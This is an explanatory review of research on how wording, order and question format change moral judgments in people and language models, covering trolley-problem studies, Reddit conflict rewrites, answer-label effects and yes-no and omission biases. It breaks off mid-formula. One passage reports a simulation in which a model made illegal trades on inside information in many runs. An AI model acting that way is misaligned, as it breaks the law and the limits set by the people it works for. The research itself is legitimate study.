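Wiegmann and colleagues then tried to produce a larger effect. In their version, a runaway train is heading for three workers, and a man named Karl can save them only by causing someone else's death. They gave 50 participants five cases that changed gradually from Footbridge to Switch. The trapdoor case that Andow cites was one of the three in between. Half the participants started with Switch and half with Footbridge.

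| Experiment | Scale | Switch first | Switch after less acceptable cases | Footbridge in the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrinovich and O'Neill | Agreement, −5 to +5 | 2.9 | 1.5 | Not in this set |
| Lanteri and colleagues | Share who find it acceptable | 94% | 78% | 48% and 46% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | Agreement, 1 to 6 | 4.08 | 2.68 | 2.16 and 2.16 |

In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, 68% of participants who saw Switch first thought Karl should divert the train, compared with 32% of those who saw it last. (One passage of their text gives figures that differ by one person in each group.) The order therefore reversed the majority verdict and determined the answers of at least 36% of participants.

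The changes in Switch convert to d values of roughly 0.55, 0.8 and 0.95, all larger than the average effect of valence framing. But researchers chose this case because they expected it to be sensitive, and the first and last figures come from experiments with only about 60 and 50 people, respectively.

The order of the cases changed people's ratings of Switch but had no comparable effect on Footbridge. Wiegmann and colleagues asked 100 other students to judge one case each, and those who saw only Switch gave it an average rating of 4.45. People who began the series with Switch rated it similarly, while those who had first read about pushing the man in Footbridge rated Switch much lower.

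Individual participants' answers suggest that this happens because disapproval carried over from one case to the next much more often than approval did. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 still rejected diverting the train when they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of diverting it, 11 had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Footbridge.

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that this is because people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who condemns the push may justify that judgment with a principle, such as that one must not kill an innocent person, which also condemns diverting the train. Someone who approves of diverting the train may never formulate a principle, and so has none to apply to the push.

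Lanteri and colleagues suggest that pushing a man to his death provokes a strong, immediate emotional reaction that reasoning about an earlier case does little to change. In their view, diverting a trolley provokes a weaker reaction, so people's judgments depend more on reasoning, which emotion left over from Footbridge can influence. Wiegmann and colleagues allow that both explanations may be right, but their experiment could not test either.

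A simpler possibility is that ratings of Footbridge are already too low to fall much further. This might apply to Wiegmann and colleagues' participants, who rated it 2.16 on a scale that starts at 1. But nearly half of Lanteri and colleagues' participants found the push acceptable, so there was plenty of room for change in either direction.

The gradual series may explain why Wiegmann and colleagues found a larger effect than Lanteri and colleagues did. Each case differed only slightly from the one before, so people who had condemned the push may never have noticed a difference large enough to justify changing their verdict. Wiegmann and colleagues favor this explanation but did not compare a gradual series with an abrupt one.

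Other researchers have found order effects in Switch and similar cases. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow 2017) lists several, including one in Loop, a case where the side track curves back toward the five people and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on it. People are less willing to approve of diverting the trolley in Loop if they have just read a case like Footbridge than if they have just read Switch. Familiarity with the cases does not seem to prevent order effects, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found them among professional philosophers too.

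### When the same people answer twice

Most of these figures compare different groups, so they give only the lowest possible switching rate. Within-subject experiments are less common. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that used them to study valence framing, with a pooled d of 0.67. This value is not comparable with a between-subjects d, because researchers divide by the standard deviation of each person's changes in a within-subject experiment and by the standard deviation of people's answers in a between-subjects one. It therefore does not show that the effect is larger when the same people see both versions.

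Based on their within-subject study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned only some moral judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong's earlier claim was broader and concerned moral intuitions in general.

*Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference paper, reports a more recent experiment in which 1,313 participants each rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In 62% of the pairs, the two cases received different ratings. This is much higher than any switching rate in the between-subjects experiments, but it counts every difference, including a change from 5 to 6 that leaves the verdict the same. The average difference was about one point.

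Some of that difference would have appeared even if the two cases had been identical. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) found that 49% of ratings changed at least slightly when people judged the same dilemmas again about a week later. The average change across all ratings, including those that stayed the same, was a little under one point on a seven-point scale. People were therefore almost as inconsistent when rating the same dilemma twice as the participants in *Fallible but improvable* were when rating two equivalent ones.

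The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different dilemmas and scales, and people who answer twice in one session can remember what they said, whereas a week gives them time to forget. Even so, the 62% should not all be attributed to differences between the cases. When participants in *Fallible but improvable* had a chance to reconsider, they eliminated 46% of the inconsistencies and left 37% the same size or made them larger.

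In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of answers moved from one side of the scale to the other when people answered again a week later. This is the clearest measure of how often people disagreed with their earlier answers. The average reversal was 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale and larger than one would expect from people who were nearly undecided. A reversal of that size could take someone from being fairly sure that the character should sacrifice one person to being fairly sure that he should not.

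The reversals were spread across many participants and did not come mostly from a careless few. About 54% of people reversed at least one of their six answers, and only about 5% reversed three or more. The reversal rate fell slightly to 12% between the second and third sessions, so a second round of practice did not make people much more consistent.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also considered whether these dilemmas are unusually hard to answer consistently, since they set one moral concern against another. They compared the correlation between people's answers in the first two sessions with correlations from other studies. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. The correlation for the dilemmas was 0.66, the same as an earlier study had found. For questionnaires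 about general moral principles, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.82.

The dilemmas therefore do not look unusual. The comparison somewhat favors the questionnaires, because they combine several answers into one score, so random changes partly cancel out.

### Different ways of asking

People's verdicts can also depend on the method researchers use to obtain them. In a preference reversal, someone ranks one option above another by one method but below it by a second method that should give the same ranking. Psychologists have found such reversals in consumers' choices. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, found three kinds in moral judgment across six studies with 719 participants.

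In these studies, one character kills a person directly and violently to save many others, while another kills a person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save a few. Landy, Lemli and colleagues' *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, a poster on an earlier stage of the research, gives detailed figures for a version in which the direct killing saves 100 people and the indirect killing saves five.

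When separate groups rated the two actions, the direct killing averaged 0.13 and the indirect killing 1.32, where a higher number means more morally right. When one group saw both actions on the same page, the direct killing averaged 0.59 and the indirect killing 0.50. The ranking reversed, though the second result is closer to a tie. This may also not be a framing effect, because seeing the actions together makes it obvious that one saves 95 more people, a morally relevant fact that readers of a single case have no reason to consider.

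The other reversals are harder to explain this way, because everyone saw both actions. Some participants chose which action was more morally right. Others did a matching task, filling in a missing number of lives to make the two actions equally right. If someone answers that the direct killing would have to save 40 people to be as right as the indirect one, then a direct killing that saves 100 is better by their standard. Participants favored the direct killing in 60% of the pairs when they chose and in 92% when they did the matching task. Ratings gave a similar result, 53% compared with 93%.

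Landy and colleagues then had 134 undergraduates answer using both methods, in sessions about two weeks apart. The students favored the direct killing in 86% of the pairs in the matching task and in 53% when they chose or rated. At least a third of their judgments therefore depended on the method. Inconsistency between sessions alone would not produce such a large change in one direction. Students who said they trusted their intuitions were somewhat more likely to reverse (correlation of 0.24).

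The matching task may itself distort people's views. It requires participants to name a number at which the actions are equally right, so someone who thinks violent killing is wrong however many people it saves could express this only by writing an enormous number. Landy and colleagues conclude instead that people sometimes construct a moral judgment in response to the task rather than consulting a view they already hold. If so, people may have no settled opinion on some of these dilemmas.

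Changing the wording of a question can also change its meaning. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people questions about 15 short stories, using the word "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Someone who breaks a promise because of an honest mistake may have done something wrong without being blameworthy. A person can therefore answer "yes" to "wrong" and "no" to "blameworthy" without being inconsistent, and that difference would not by itself be a framing effect.

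Psychologists have also tested influences unrelated to the case or the question, such as a bad smell in the room. These are not framing effects as defined here, but critics of moral judgment often mention them alongside framing because they are just as irrelevant. The evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for wording and order effects, so they give critics of human judgment less support. Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled experiments on whether disgust from an unrelated source affects moral judgment and, according to McDonald and colleagues, found that the effect is not as strong as many moral psychologists claim.

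### Which judgments are stable?

The companions-in-guilt reply works only if people's verdicts change often, and whether they do depends on the verdict. Order effects suggest that people's opposition to pushing the man in Footbridge is more stable than their approval of diverting the trolley in Switch. But these effects are measured in averages, which could stay the same if people switched in opposite directions. Tracking how often each person's verdict changes when the question is repeated avoids this problem, and it shows a similar contrast.

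In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 10% of people reversed their answer to Footbridge after a week, compared with 8% for the surgeon and 20% for the bystander who could divert poisonous gas, the dilemma that most resembles Switch. People change their minds more about diverting a threat toward someone than about attacking someone directly, whether or not the presentation has changed. Dilemmas about diverting a threat therefore provide stronger evidence for the claim that human moral judgment is unreliable.

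Widespread agreement on a moral judgment doesn't reliably show that the judgment is stable. Lanteri and colleagues' participants agreed almost unanimously about Switch when they read it first, yet the order changed their answers by 16 points. They were almost evenly divided about Footbridge, and the order made little difference. Many of those who approved of diverting the trolley may have had little conviction, while people on both sides of Footbridge may have held their views more firmly. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments measured conviction directly.

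Judgments about which facts matter morally resist framing better than overall verdicts do, but they are not completely consistent either. In one experiment, Andow asked 204 people about both Switch and a version of Footbridge, including whether the death of the one person counted against the action and whether saving the five counted in its favor. The answers should be the same for both cases, since a rescue is a reason to act even when other reasons outweigh it. But 17% gave inconsistent answers about the death and 20% about the rescue. Some may have thought they were being asked whether the action was right overall, a misunderstanding that Dabbagh later tried to prevent.

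Much less is known about how wording and order affect ordinary moral convictions, such as that it is wrong to cheat a friend. About 90% of the between-subjects results that McDonald and colleagues classified for risk to human life involved such a risk, and most experiments on order effects use trolley problems or similar cases. The questionnaires that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite come closer to everyday morality. They cite two studies in which people answered the same widely used questionnaire twice. In both, answers were most stable about purity, which includes sexual and religious standards, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.75, and least stable about fairness, at 0.68 and 0.46. Because the questions were the same each time, these figures don't show how much a change of wording or order would alter the answers.

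## How much do wording, order and format change language models' moral judgments?

Researchers can test a language model's consistency more thoroughly than a person's. They can ask it thousands of questions, and if each one starts a new conversation, the model does not remember its earlier answers. They can also isolate the effect of very small changes, such as relabeling the answer options.

### Labels and the order of the options

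Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested changes of this kind on dilemmas about self-driving cars. In each, the brakes fail and the car will kill one of two groups. For example, driving on kills three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light, while swerving into a barrier kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The model has to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". Kazuhiro Takemoto had put such dilemmas to several models in 2024 and concluded that the models share some human preferences, such as saving people rather than pets.

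Oh and Demberg changed the answer labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and gave the dilemmas to LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from Meta. With the original labels, 53% of its valid answers were "Case 1". With the letters, nearly all were "(B)". The change almost entirely reversed the preferences that Oh and Demberg calculated from the model's answers.

A model that always gives the same answer should not appear to have any preferences, but this one did because Takemoto's program had distributed the options unevenly. When a dilemma set pets against people, Case 1 spared the pets about three times in four, so a model that tended to answer "Case 1" would seem to value pets more.

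After correcting the imbalance, Oh and Demberg tested four models with 16 versions of the prompt. The largest, LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, was the most consistent. Switching from numbers to letters changed 20% of its answers, and swapping the order of the two cases changed 19%. Only 13% of its answers were the same in all 16 versions, compared with about 1% or less for each of the other three models.

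Oh and Demberg did not measure how often a model's answers change when the same prompt is repeated, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with the prompt. The smallest edits, such as different punctuation between the instructions and the cases, changed about 11% of the large model's answers. Repeating the same prompt would probably have changed no more than that, so the labels and the order still had a real effect.

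The effect depended heavily on which groups the model had to choose between. Oh and Demberg selected dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one respect, and checked whether the large model gave the same answer to three versions of the prompt. Its answers differed in 16% of cases on average when the choice was between people and pets, and in 70% when it was between men and women. Guessing would produce 75%, since three random answers to a two-option question all agree a quarter of the time.

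Oh and Demberg take such results as evidence that the models cannot reason about moral dilemmas. But near-random answers may be appropriate when the only difference is the victims' sex, because most people would say this should not matter. A judge who must choose between two options they think equally good might well pick whichever comes first. So the rule that at least half of all switches are errors does not apply here. The model's inconsistency is harder to excuse when one option saves more lives, and its answers differed in 22% of those cases.

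Oh and Demberg also gave the models an easy choice, in which one option kills several people and the other kills nobody. The large model chose correctly 99% of the time when the cases were numbered and 94% when they were lettered, so it could follow the instructions, and its trouble came from the dilemmas themselves.

All of these models are now old, and Oh and Demberg did not try the reworded prompts on GPT-4, the most capable model in their study. Position still affects more recent results. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options changed 14.3% of a model's verdicts on ambiguous scenarios, and 6.6% after training meant to make it more decisive. Models can also show yes–no bias, a tendency to keep giving the same answer when the question is reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that the biases it measured were mostly smaller when models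 such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering.

### Rewriting everyday conflicts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on conflicts from ordinary life, rather than on runaway trolleys or self-driving cars that must choose whom to kill. It used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the posts dated from January to March 2025, which reduced the chance that the models had seen them in training.

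GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Each model judged the original post three times, and its most common answer became the reference verdict. The model then judged 11 altered versions once each, which produced 129,156 judgments in total.

A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the altered versions. Three made surface edits: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail, or adding an irrelevant one such as the weather. Two dealt with point of view; one kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon, and the other told the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person". The other six added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

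Two reviewers read 100 altered posts. Both judged that all 100 kept the core moral conflict, and 94% passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording. The failures were minor, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence.

| Model | Surface edits | Changed point of view | Persuasive remarks | Posts with any disagreement in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
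| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The first three columns show how often a verdict differed from the reference. The rate was 7.5% for surface edits, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of that to ordinary inconsistency, because each model's own verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of the original posts.

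This comparison is too favorable to the models, because the last column counts a post if any of the three runs differed. When three answers split two to one, only one departs from the majority, so a fourth judgment of the unaltered post would have differed from the reference verdict at one-third to two-thirds of the rate in the last column. For GPT-4.1 that is about 1% to 3%, well below the 7.3% of verdicts that changed after surface edits. For DeepSeek V3 it is about 4% to 9%, so chance could explain all of its 8.2%. Surface edits therefore probably changed some verdicts, but not many.

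Based on the same figures, two identical runs would differ on an estimated 3% of posts for GPT-4.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V3, because two of the three pairs of answers in each two-to-one split disagree.

Some surface edits may also have removed relevant facts. One deleted a sentence giving the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. The third-person versions changed 27.3% of verdicts and the first-person versions 21.3%, far more than chance can explain. In 37.9% of the conflicts, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but changed with the point of view.

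Part of the effect may come from asking a slightly different question. The first-person versions replaced "AITA", short for "Am I the asshole?", with "Am I at fault?", and a person can be at fault without having behaved like an asshole. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also adapted the instructions to each format.

The third-person versions may also have misled the models about the source of the story. Readers may discount some of a first-person post because they know it gives only one side, whereas a third-person account sounds more neutral. But a reader who trusted the account more should blame the other party more often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found instead that changing the point of view led to fewer verdicts against either side alone and more that blamed everyone or no one. They acknowledge that their rewrites may have subtly changed how intentional an action seemed or how close the people were.

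The persuasive remarks are weaker evidence of a framing effect, because some of them add information. If a narrator admits to having reacted this way before, a judge has some reason to blame them more. However, the models also tended to blame narrators more when they defended themselves. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three blamed him when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question.

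Some changes of verdict, such as from "you are at fault" to "everyone is at fault", do not affect whether the narrator is to blame. Across the 11 kinds of rewriting, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and 58% of those changes reversed whether the narrator was to blame, which is about 7% of all judgments.

These changes were concentrated in hard cases. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed more than twice as often as verdicts that blamed one side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had each model judge 200 of the original posts 15 times. They found that a model was roughly twice as likely to change its verdict when the post was rewritten if its answers to the original had varied a lot. A user could therefore get some idea of how fragile a verdict is by asking for it several times. But a stable answer is only partly reassuring, since GPT-4.1 rarely gave different verdicts on the same post and still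 changed 17% of its verdicts when the point of view changed.

### Changing how the question is asked

In another experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions instead of the posts. They had originally asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on 100 posts. Moving the original instructions into the system prompt, where developers usually put general directions for a model, changed 22.5%. That share ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1, the model whose verdicts changed least when the same prompt was repeated.

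When the models received only the post, with no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. They often responded with sympathy and practical advice, and in 21% of cases they gave no verdict. They blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had to give a verdict.

In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict under all three ways of asking: with the explanation first, with the instructions in the system prompt, and with no instructions.

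The last of these accounts for much of the disagreement, but it is a questionable test of consistency. Someone can offer sympathy when nobody has asked for a verdict, and assign blame when asked for one, without contradicting themselves. Another model also had to infer a verdict from each piece of free-form advice, which is difficult even for people. Two human annotators assigned the same verdict to only 66% of a sample, although they agreed 89% of the time on whether the advice blamed the narrator. When all three ways of asking required a verdict, about 65% of verdicts on the unaltered posts stayed the same.

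Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked matters more than how the story is told, but their figures do not establish this because the two experiments used different mixtures of cases. In the full set of posts, about 56% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these verdicts were the most stable. The smaller sample was split equally among the four categories of blame, which made it harder to judge consistently. The effect of putting the explanation first is still important because it persists when the story and the available verdicts are identical.

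### What the reasoning traces showed

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the sample of 1,200 posts to four models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. On average, 19.4% of their verdicts changed, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. Reasoning did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it, since the sample had an unusually high share of difficult cases.

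Three of these models show their reasoning, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 traces of it. They looked for verification, where a model checks its conclusion against the facts or considers another interpretation. Two people labeled 100 traces by hand and agreed about 95% of the time on whether verification was present. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled the rest, using examples from the hand-labeled traces.

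Models verified their answers in 45.8% of the traces, and verification was associated with less stable verdicts. When a model verified its answer under all three ways of asking, it reached the same verdict each time in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when it never verified. QwQ-32B verified most often and was the least consistent. In its traces, it often switched back and forth between verdicts, with interjections such as "but wait", without settling on a principle.

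When one model verified its answer to a post, the others usually did too, which suggests that difficult conflicts cause both the checking and the inconsistency. To test whether checking itself makes answers less consistent, researchers would have to vary the amount of checking on the same posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also suspect that the explanations justify a verdict after the fact, because the explanations' tone and moral vocabulary changed along with the presentation. If so, a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the wording did not affect the verdict.

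### Results for newer models

Two studies of more recent models appear to contradict each other. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on ten pairs of scenarios that described the same situation in different words. Every model gave the same verdict to both versions of at least nine pairs, with or without its reasoning mode.

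Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models the role of an agent that has to act. In one scenario, the agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, it can sell an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it can tell a bank customer how the bank uses their data or only link to the policy. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and ran each version 100 times.

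Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action up to 99 percentage points more often under one paraphrase of a situation than under another. The largest gap was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and more than 50 for eight of the nine models. In Madur's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on at most one pair in ten.

Part of the explanation is that Libert and colleagues report the largest gap for each model. With five paraphrases of each of 15 combinations of scenario and severity, a single pair of paraphrases can produce an extreme result even if most make little difference. Madur's test was too small to be very reassuring. If a model gives the same verdict on nine of ten pairs, the true rate at which it changes its verdict could easily be anywhere from almost zero to 30%.

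The scenarios also differed in difficulty. Many of Madur's came from well-known philosophical examples, and Madur warns that the models may have memorized the usual answers. Libert and colleagues designed theirs so that both actions were defensible, and measured what the agent did rather than what it judged to be right. In the banking scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the information almost every time at every level of severity. No single figure describes how consistent a model is, as with people's answers to Switch and Footbridge.

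Libert and colleagues also found that the models responded to morally relevant changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it was cheap and 2% of the time when it would cost up to half the customer's monthly pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the model's choices moved almost steadily in one direction as severity increased, or stayed about the same. Both wording and relevant facts therefore affected the models' choices, which makes them harder to debunk by Kahane's standard.

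How often newer models give different answers to the same question depends on the question and on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Madur asked every question three times and found that a model's verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Libert and colleagues report much less stable behavior in a simulation where a model can trade illegally on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 made illegal trades in 5% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53% at 0.6, so two runs would disagree about 10% of the time at the lower setting and 50% at the higher one. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature.

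Newer models also appear susceptible to the kind of wording that Tversky and Kahneman tested. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), describing outcomes as losses instead of gains shifted the advice of all seven models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the questions were about which risks to take and did not ask for moral judgments.

### Moral competence and consistent rankings

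A model that always answered "no" would pass any test of whether paraphrasing a question changes its answer, so researchers also need to know what a model's answers depend on. In *Nature* (2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues adapted the distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it.

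Performance alone is weak evidence of competence because a model may have learned the standard answers to standard questions. Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it. They propose that researchers write unfamiliar questions and then vary both relevant and irrelevant details, as co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent judge should respond to that difference, but not to whether the deception happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

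In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one minimal requirement of competence. A judge who weighs moral considerations against each other should be able to rank wrongs from worst to least bad. Such a ranking must be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as wrong as B, and B is at least as wrong as C, then A is at least as wrong as C.

Their example is a model that has to choose between three military targets. Hitting A would force civilians to watch soldiers die, hitting B would destroy an ally's tanks, and hitting C would destroy an important religious site. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If each target had a score for wrongness, the first two judgments would require A's score to be higher than C's, but the third would require it to be lower. No set of scores can satisfy all three judgments,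 so the model cannot have reached them by comparing the options on a single scale of wrongness.

Wasson and colleagues used short descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They asked five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) to choose the worse act in each of the 21 possible pairs. They did this with six sets of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair in both orders. This produced 60 sets of 21 choices.

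Wasson and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning, because they needed the probability a model assigned to each answer and could read it directly only if the answer was the first thing the model produced. The results may therefore not apply to models that reason before answering.

Of the 60 choice sets, 36 passed the weaker test, meaning that some ranking of the seven wrongs agreed with every choice the model was more likely than not to make. Only 8 passed a stricter version, which required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

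The 36 is well above what chance would produce. There are about 2.1 million possible patterns of choices, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. If a model picked the worse act in each pair by tossing a coin, fewer than one set in 400 would pass. The models' choices therefore had a good deal of structure, even where they did not fit a ranking perfectly.

Another test allowed a model to switch at random between several rankings. This matters because Haas and colleagues think a model with many users should be able to accommodate different moral outlooks. A mixture of sensible rankings can look like a cycle. Suppose a judge ranks targets A, B and C from worst to least bad, choosing the order ABC 40% of the time and BCA, CAB and CBA 20% of the time each. The judge would then call A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each 60% of the time. Only 13 of the 60 choice sets fit such a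 mixture, so differing outlooks do not explain most of the inconsistency.

Reversing the order within each pair had the clearest framing effect. It changed the ranking or the places where the choices violated transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six comparisons. In one of Grok's comparisons, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

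That example is extreme, and the 26 out of 30 counts changed rankings, not switched choices. A single reversal among 21 choices is enough to change a ranking, for example by making two neighboring wrongs trade places. This can happen when a model rates them almost equally bad and slightly favors whichever comes first. Wasson and colleagues show that few of these rankings are exactly reproducible, but not that most of the individual choices depended on the order.

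They also averaged each model's answers across all the descriptions and both orders, as many researchers do. Four of the five models then fit a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Averaging the two orders can cancel a preference for the first option, so the result may reveal a real tendency. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual choice sets. Someone who asks a model about a particular case gets a single answer rather than an average, so a study that reports only averages would make the model look more dependable than it is.

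## Are models more affected than people when both answer the same dilemmas?

The experiments described so far mostly gave people and models different dilemmas, so they cannot show which are more sensitive to wording. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave both the same dilemmas. They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, sometimes asking the model for advice and sometimes asking it to answer as a research participant would.

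In the first of the four studies, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes 13 as moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine as collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought. The moral dilemmas set the benefits of an option against a moral rule, while the collective action problems set a person's own interests against the good of a group.

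The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, which is a difference in moral outlook, not a framing effect. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. Cheung and colleagues describe this as omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. According to Dolan, the models favored inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so strict obedience to rules cannot explain the preference.

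### Inaction and the word "no"

If a question asks whether to do something, "no" means doing nothing. A model that prefers inaction and a model that tends to say "no" would then give the same answers. Researchers can distinguish them only by varying both which option requires action and which option the question asks about.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a roommate who needs help when you have a meeting. If you are already on the call, helping means leaving it. If you are sitting with your roommate before the meeting starts, helping means staying where you are. Asking about each option in each situation produces four questions:

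| Situation | Question | Someone who always helps | Someone who always does nothing | Someone who always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate | Do you go to the meeting? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who always helps and someone who always does nothing would each say "no" to two of the four questions. If a judge says "no" more than half the time across all four, the excess must come from yes–no bias. A wish to help and a habit of saying "no" each lead to inaction in exactly two cases, so neither can explain an excess of inaction.

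*Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, a preprint by Cheung and colleagues, used rewordings of this kind in its second study, which included 474 people. The models still preferred inaction, and all except GPT-4o also had a bias toward "no" that people did not share.

The third study replicated both biases with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media reports that the yes–no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. The models' bias was therefore about two to seven times as large as people's.

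According to 404 Media, these questions asked whether you are the asshole for doing something, or for not doing it. If that was the exact wording, answering "no" both times can be consistent, since both choices might be acceptable. But people could have reasoned this way too, and their answers were much more balanced.

The models' omission bias was also large. 404 Media reports that on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it did not. A researcher who asked only about cases where helping required no action would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly altruistic.

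It is less clear that omission bias is a framing effect. Many philosophers think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to prevent the same harm. If they are right, a good judge should sometimes treat acting and not acting differently. No similar argument justifies yes–no bias when the two questions are about the same choice.

### The role of chatbot training

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had further training as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from chatbot training.

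Maier told Dolan that the human ratings developers rely on in this training are not enough to detect these biases. Someone who rates a single answer cannot tell whether the model would have contradicted it if the question had been reversed.

The comparison covers only one family of models. The text-prediction version's lack of a bias is also weak evidence that it judges consistently, because a model that answered at random would have neither bias.

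### Word, position and verdict

When a question ends with "answer yes or no", a model may favor "no" because of the word itself, because it is the last option, or because it is the negative verdict. In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) tried to separate these effects in ten newer models, using 23 configurations with different reasoning settings. The study collected 1,353,104 answers to 20 dilemmas, 19 of which came word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Several models refused to judge two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis uses the other 18.

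Huang first reverses the question. One version asks "Do you APPROVE" of an action and the other asks "Do you OPPOSE" it, with no other change. Let A be the share of "yes" answers about approving and O the share of "yes" answers about opposing. A judge who treats the verbs as opposites will say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so A + O = 1. The yes–no bias is

b = A + O − 1,

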